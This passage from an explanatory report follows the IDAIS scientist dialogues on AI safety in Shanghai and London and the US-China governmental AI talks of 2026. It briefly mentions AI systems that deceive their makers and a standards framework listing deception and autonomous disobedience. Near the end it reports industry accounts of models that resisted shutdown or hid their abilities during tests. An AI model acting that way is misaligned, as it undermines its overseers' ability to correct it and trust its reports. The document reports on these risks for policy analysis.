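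Spending on safety research is easier to check than its success. The Oxford and Beijing statements had set a target of a third of research and development budgets, which an auditor could in principle have checked against a company's accounts. The published summaries of the Shanghai demand give no figure. Even if they did, a company could relabel ordinary reliability work as safety research, and a large budget would not guarantee a safe design.

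### Meetings with officials and executives

After their technical discussions, the scientists presented the statement to senior Chinese officials and executives of Chinese technology companies. IDAIS did not name them, so the officials could have been ministers, advisers or city employees. It also reported no reaction, so it is not known what the officials thought of the demands, whereas after the Beijing dialogue the organisers had written that officials were enthusiastic.

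A better-documented meeting took place on 24 July, while the dialogue was still under way, when Hinton met Chen Jining, who leads the Communist Party in Shanghai and sits on the Politburo, a group of 24 top officials. Yao, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Craig Mundie, an adviser to Microsoft, also attended. Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai hosts AI leaders ahead of WAIC* (2025) describes the guests as experts attending WAIC and does not mention IDAIS. Schmidt and Mundie did not sign the Shanghai Consensus, and the meeting took place a day before the reported signing. It was therefore probably a WAIC reception rather than the organisers' presentation of the statement, though Hinton and Yao could have mentioned the statement there.

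According to the city's English report, Chen called AI a strategic priority for Shanghai, and the guests praised the city's industry and governance. Concordia AI quotes more about safety from the official accounts, including the guests' view that progress "must be balanced with safety". During WAIC, Hinton also met Long Teng, a vice minister of science and technology, and told him that AI must remain under human control. Neither official account identifies the specific dangers they discussed.

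Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue, all participants, then appeared publicly with officials at a session on development and safety that CnAISDA organised on WAIC's first day. There, Huo Fupeng, who heads a centre at the National Development and Reform Commission, said that several institutions had set up CnAISDA "with the support of the government". Concordia AI considered this the first time an official had publicly confirmed that support. Huo's remark makes the commission a more likely source of the network's support, but he did not mention money and was talking about CnAISDA, not IDAIS.

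The Shanghai Consensus partly overlapped with what the Chinese authorities announced at WAIC. Premier Li Qiang said that humans should always control AI. A "Global AI Governance Action Plan" called for risk assessments, mutual recognition of safety tests between countries, and more safety research. However, WAIC opened the day after the dialogue ended, so officials had almost certainly drafted the speech and the plan before the scientists signed their statement. The similarities are better evidence that the scientists' concerns were already acceptable to the Chinese government than that the statement changed policy.

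Li also proposed a global AI cooperation organisation, tentatively based in Shanghai. Its announced goals were innovation, wider access to AI and coordinated governance, and they did not mention verifying red lines. Yao told Jin that Shanghai could become one of the world's most important centres for governing AI safety because it could attract experts from abroad. The city therefore had a reason to welcome the dialogue whether or not its officials agreed with the scientists about the danger.

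## Chinese institutions and unofficial safety talks after July 2025

The next dialogue took place in London, and no Chinese host appears in the published accounts, but Chinese universities kept working with the Safe AI Forum. In 2026, the Chinese and American governments began official talks on AI.

### The forum's visits in March 2026

In March 2026 Fynn Heide led a Safe AI Forum delegation to China. At Tsinghua University, the delegation visited the College of Artificial Intelligence, where Yao is also dean, and held a joint seminar on AI safety. Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026), a news item from Yao's other institute at the university, mentions the visit but not what the two sides discussed.

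On 10 March, the forum organised an afternoon workshop at Fudan University in Shanghai with Fudan's Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (CGAIG) and a research centre at Tongji University. Nearly twenty people came. According to CGAIG's *Global AI Governance Workshop* (2026), Emmie Hine, a research fellow at the forum, recommended ways for China to regulate its most advanced models. Sabrina Shih, a visiting researcher at the forum, spoke about how China and the United States could verify each other's behaviour, a question the Shanghai Consensus had left open. She distinguished verification through oversight, proofs and infrastructure, which presumably mean inspections, technical evidence from developers, and monitoring of chips and data centres.

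Gao Qiqi, a CGAIG researcher who had signed the Consensus, warned about artificial general intelligence and called on all countries to take its governance seriously. The participants reached a "preliminary consensus" on further work together, but CGAIG does not say what they agreed.

### The London dialogue

The fifth dialogue took place at the Royal Society from 17 to 19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum hosted it with the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford. Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin attended with the other two founders of the series, Bengio and Russell.

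The Oxford and Venice dialogues also had no Chinese partner, so only two of the five meetings have had one. The organisers can evidently bring senior Chinese scientists to a meeting without a Chinese host.

The scientists had worried in Shanghai about AI systems that deceive their makers, and in London they discussed people who use AI to attack others. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints their statement in Chinese and English. The signatories expected that, within a year, individuals and groups with very few resources would gain some cyberattack capabilities that only states used to have. Frontier models could already find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser.

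They thought biological misuse was less immediate. In two years, AI systems had gone from scoring well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at writing laboratory protocols and troubleshooting experiments. Doing the experiments is harder, and as of mid-2025 AI could help non-experts with only some steps of the laboratory work.

The signatories asked governments and developers to agree on thresholds for the cyber capabilities of AI models. Developers would have to test any model that reached a threshold before releasing it, and might have to delay the release while defenders fixed the weaknesses it could exploit. The signatories wanted a "legal compact" for this because they did not think voluntary commitments were enough. For biology, they called for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA and other nucleic acids. They also proposed graded oversight of AI models, similar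 to the safety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous microbes.

Some of these measures would especially affect the many Chinese developers that publish their models' weights. The signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models. They also recommended research on removing dangerous biological knowledge from training data, one of the few protections that might still work after users download a model.

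The subject was probably easier for both governments than the one in Shanghai, because officials can worry about terrorists and criminals without admitting that their own country's models might escape control. The London signatories still mentioned loss of control, but as a later danger, and said the problems in cybersecurity should serve as a warning of it.

The English text ends with "trillions of dollars and millions of lives at stake", but the official Chinese translation has hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives. This looks like a slip, since there is no obvious political reason for the difference.

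### What Chinese hosts contribute

At Fudan, the Chinese partners provided a university room, about half of the main speakers, and the chairs of two of the three sessions. They also brought in researchers from other policy institutes in Shanghai. Two more organisations, the Fudan Development Institute and the Shanghai Association for AI and Social Development, gave "support", which could mean money or just publicity. CGAIG mentions no sum and lists no government officials among the participants. An afternoon in a university seminar room costs little, so the largest contribution was probably staff time.

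Tsinghua's dialogue with the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, seems to have mainly provided continuity. In Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), R. David Edelman drew on seven years in a track-two dialogue on AI and national security, probably this one, which would make it several years older than IDAIS. People who meet for that long can return to a disagreement when circumstances change, which is hard to do at a single conference. Edelman also discussed the two countries' shared concern about AI-enabled cyber and biological risks, the subjects of the London dialogue two months earlier. Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy has also produced a comparative study, *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*.

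Concordia AI is a useful comparison because it is not a state institution. In July 2024 it held a forum on frontier AI safety during WAIC. Concordia AI (2024) reported that Zhuang Mudi, a deputy secretary-general of the city government, opened the event. The directors of two large Chinese laboratories spoke, as did Bengio and the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Concordia's staff hosted the event and chaired most of the discussions. An organisation outside the state could therefore attract a city official and senior scientists, although being part of a government-backed conference helped.

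None of these accounts says what the Chinese side spent. The documented contributions are rooms, staff and well-known participants, and sometimes access to officials.

### Why the authorities support such talks

Singer and colleagues concluded that the government backed the CnAISDA network mainly because it wanted a role in global governance. They also thought the scientists appeared genuinely concerned about catastrophic risks. The two are compatible, because a government that wants influence abroad benefits from sincere scientists. Foreign experts would soon lose interest in colleagues who only pretended to be worried.

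At Concordia's forum, Zhuang said that Shanghai was committed to a leading role in AI safety and governance and would support researchers in the field. The city is also the planned home of the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which Premier Li Qiang proposed at the 2025 WAIC.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants an international agreement to prevent the development of superintelligence, is more hopeful about China's intentions. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China*, a memo last updated in October 2026, collects statements by Chinese leaders, diplomats and scientists as evidence that they want to coordinate. MIRI has a reason to look for encouraging signs, because its goal depends on Chinese cooperation. Most of the statements are speeches, which commit a government to very little.

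In September 2026 TC260, China's main standards committee for cybersecurity and AI, published a new version of its AI safety framework. It listed deception and autonomous disobedience among the risks of AI models, and warned that AI's self-improvement might outpace human control. This technical document, which is in the memo, is better evidence than a speech in Davos because later standards may build on it, giving Chinese developers more reason to study it.

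The same month, however, China's foreign ministry dismissed American calls to slow frontier AI development as "fearmongering", according to *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026). The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP) is an American think tank concerned with technological competition. Chinese officials may well take the danger seriously and still suspect that a slowdown would preserve the American lead.

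*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, August 2026) described China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions for governing AI. Twenty-nine countries had signed the agreement to establish WAICO in July. In June, 34 other countries had joined the United States in a statement that favoured AI-driven growth. But participants in the Brookings discussion for which the briefing was written saw international forums converging on a similar list of risks, including biological ones. The divide seems to be more about which institutions should govern AI than about what the risks are.

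Specialists on Chinese technology policy gave more explanations in a *Forum* on the 2026 WAIC published by DigiChina, a Stanford University project. Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China saw WAICO as a bid to compete with the United States and to draw developing countries towards Chinese AI. Xiaomeng Lu of Eurasia Group, a political risk consultancy, pointed to the progress of Chinese models. In Lu's account, Chinese officials could treat the dangers of the most capable systems as distant while Chinese models lagged, but as the models approached the frontier, officials had more reason to show foreign governments and customers that they understood those dangers.

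### Advantages and risks of a state-backed host

The best argument for a state-backed host is that it gives scientists access to officials. After both the Beijing and Shanghai dialogues, the scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials, while neither Tsinghua account of the London dialogue mentions such a meeting. Singer and colleagues explain that academics in China are often the main channel through which policy ideas reach leaders. But Yao and Xue Lan already know many officials and could pass on a statement signed in London. A meeting in China probably matters more because officials can question the foreign scientists directly.

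A Chinese host can also protect its participants politically. Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster, has warned that safety talks could become another American attempt to contain China's technology. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) treats the warning as a sign of Beijing's main concern. American arguments for the talks can increase this suspicion. Former US officials recommended the talks partly because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026).

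Chinese scientists are harder to accuse of helping a rival when a trusted Chinese institution has invited them and approved the programme. Yao and Zhang attended the London dialogue without this protection, but because both are famous, they need it less than a young researcher would.

The main objection is that such a host may limit what people say. Singer and colleagues note that Chinese university presidents are generally Communist Party officials and that research priorities follow national goals. Fudan's centre can sound like the government. In a commentary on the May 2026 summit between Trump and Xi, CGAIG (2026) praised the "new vision" of relations that the two leaders promoted and called the prospects for cooperation on AI promising. But the centre had earlier let a foreign researcher tell a Chinese audience how China should regulate its developers.

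The IDAIS statements don't show that a state-backed host produces weaker demands. The scientists made some of their most specific requests, such as the registration of powerful models, in Beijing, where their partner was the state-funded BAAI. The London meeting had no Chinese host, and its statement is also detailed. However, a host might have the most influence over which subjects participants avoid, and the published statements don't record those. For example, a particular Chinese company's safety failures might never reach the agenda.

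Financial dependence on Chinese partners is a smaller worry. The Safe AI Forum's known donors are in the West, so the dialogues could continue even if a Chinese partner withdrew its rooms and staff.

### The official talks of 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026, and he and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Official engagement on AI safety had stopped for about two years. The first session took place in September, during trade consultations in the United States, Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reported. Thorbecke had argued two weeks earlier that the safety talks should be kept separate from economic competition so that neither side could use them as a bargaining chip.

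*Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) reported that the two governments also discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. When Xi visited Washington later that month, the leaders agreed to establish the dialogue formally and to open a channel for such incidents. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

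The White House said that the US and Chinese governments had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese announcement quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) still refers to AI.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The next session of the dialogue was also due that month. On the 24th, Gilad Abiri (2026) still described it as scheduled for November in *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, an opinion article for the Chinese news outlet Caixin. It is unclear whether the session took place.

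### Possible influence of the Shanghai Consensus

The passages in which the two governments announced their dialogue do not mention IDAIS or the Shanghai Consensus. Any argument that either influenced the dialogue must therefore rely on similar content and suitable timing, and most of the similarities have other likely explanations.

The Consensus had asked developers to prove their models safe before release. Before the Shenzhen summit, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, The Straits Times, 2026). The US government had already made testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, so American officials did not need the Consensus to think of this. In June 2026, Trump signed an order under which developers could voluntarily give the government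 up to 30 days of access before a release. An exchange of methods would also not require developers to prove their models safe. Abiri, writing after the summit, was still proposing such requirements as the next subject for the talks.

Schaefer expected Xi's speech at the 2026 WAIC to lead to more testing before release in China and stricter rules there on what companies may publish. Lu observed that China still imposed only modest requirements on general-purpose models. In the speech, Xi also repeated China's commitment to open-source AI, which does not suggest that the government was about to adopt the delays the London signatories wanted for open-weight models.

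Li proposed WAICO only a day after the Shanghai dialogue ended, so it was almost certainly not a response to the signatories' wish for an international body to coordinate red lines. Tanner and colleagues, writing a year later, mention no power for WAICO to inspect models or enforce red lines.

The incident channel is closer to the London statement, in which the scientists asked leading AI countries to share signs of AI-enabled cyberattacks and said the United States and China had a particular responsibility to coordinate. But Bessent had also pressed for the channel. According to Sputnik's *中国外交部谈中美人工智能对话机制* (2026), a foreign reporter suggested at a Chinese foreign ministry briefing on 28 September that the new arrangement reflected American thinking more than Chinese. The spokesman, Guo Jiakun, replied that China had always wanted the United Nations to be the main forum. If scientists did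 inspire the channel, they may have done so through the US government.

Shanghai officials were also already familiar with the demand for safe-by-design research. A year before the Consensus, Bengio had called for investment in it at Concordia's 2024 forum, which a city official opened. In July 2026, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, was still waiting to see whether Xi's speech would lead to more technical safety research.

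The evidence of influence is strongest for the general warning in the Consensus. At the 2026 WAIC, Xi called for better measures to "forestall loss of control", which Arcesati considered his first known reference to that risk specifically for AI. Two months later, TC260 included deception in its framework. The Shanghai signatories had stressed both dangers, and several of them advise the government or belong to institutions that do.

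TC260's experts could also have learned about the problem directly from developers' research, since the committee discussed AI industry reports of models that resisted shutdown or hid their abilities during tests. Arcesati also doubted that Chinese leaders meant the same thing by "control" as foreign safety researchers. An essay in the party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, used the idea more broadly to include human judgement and power in a world with AI. Even if scientists such as Yao and Xue helped change Xi's mind, they had years of other opportunities to do so, and the three days of talks in Shanghai may have added little.
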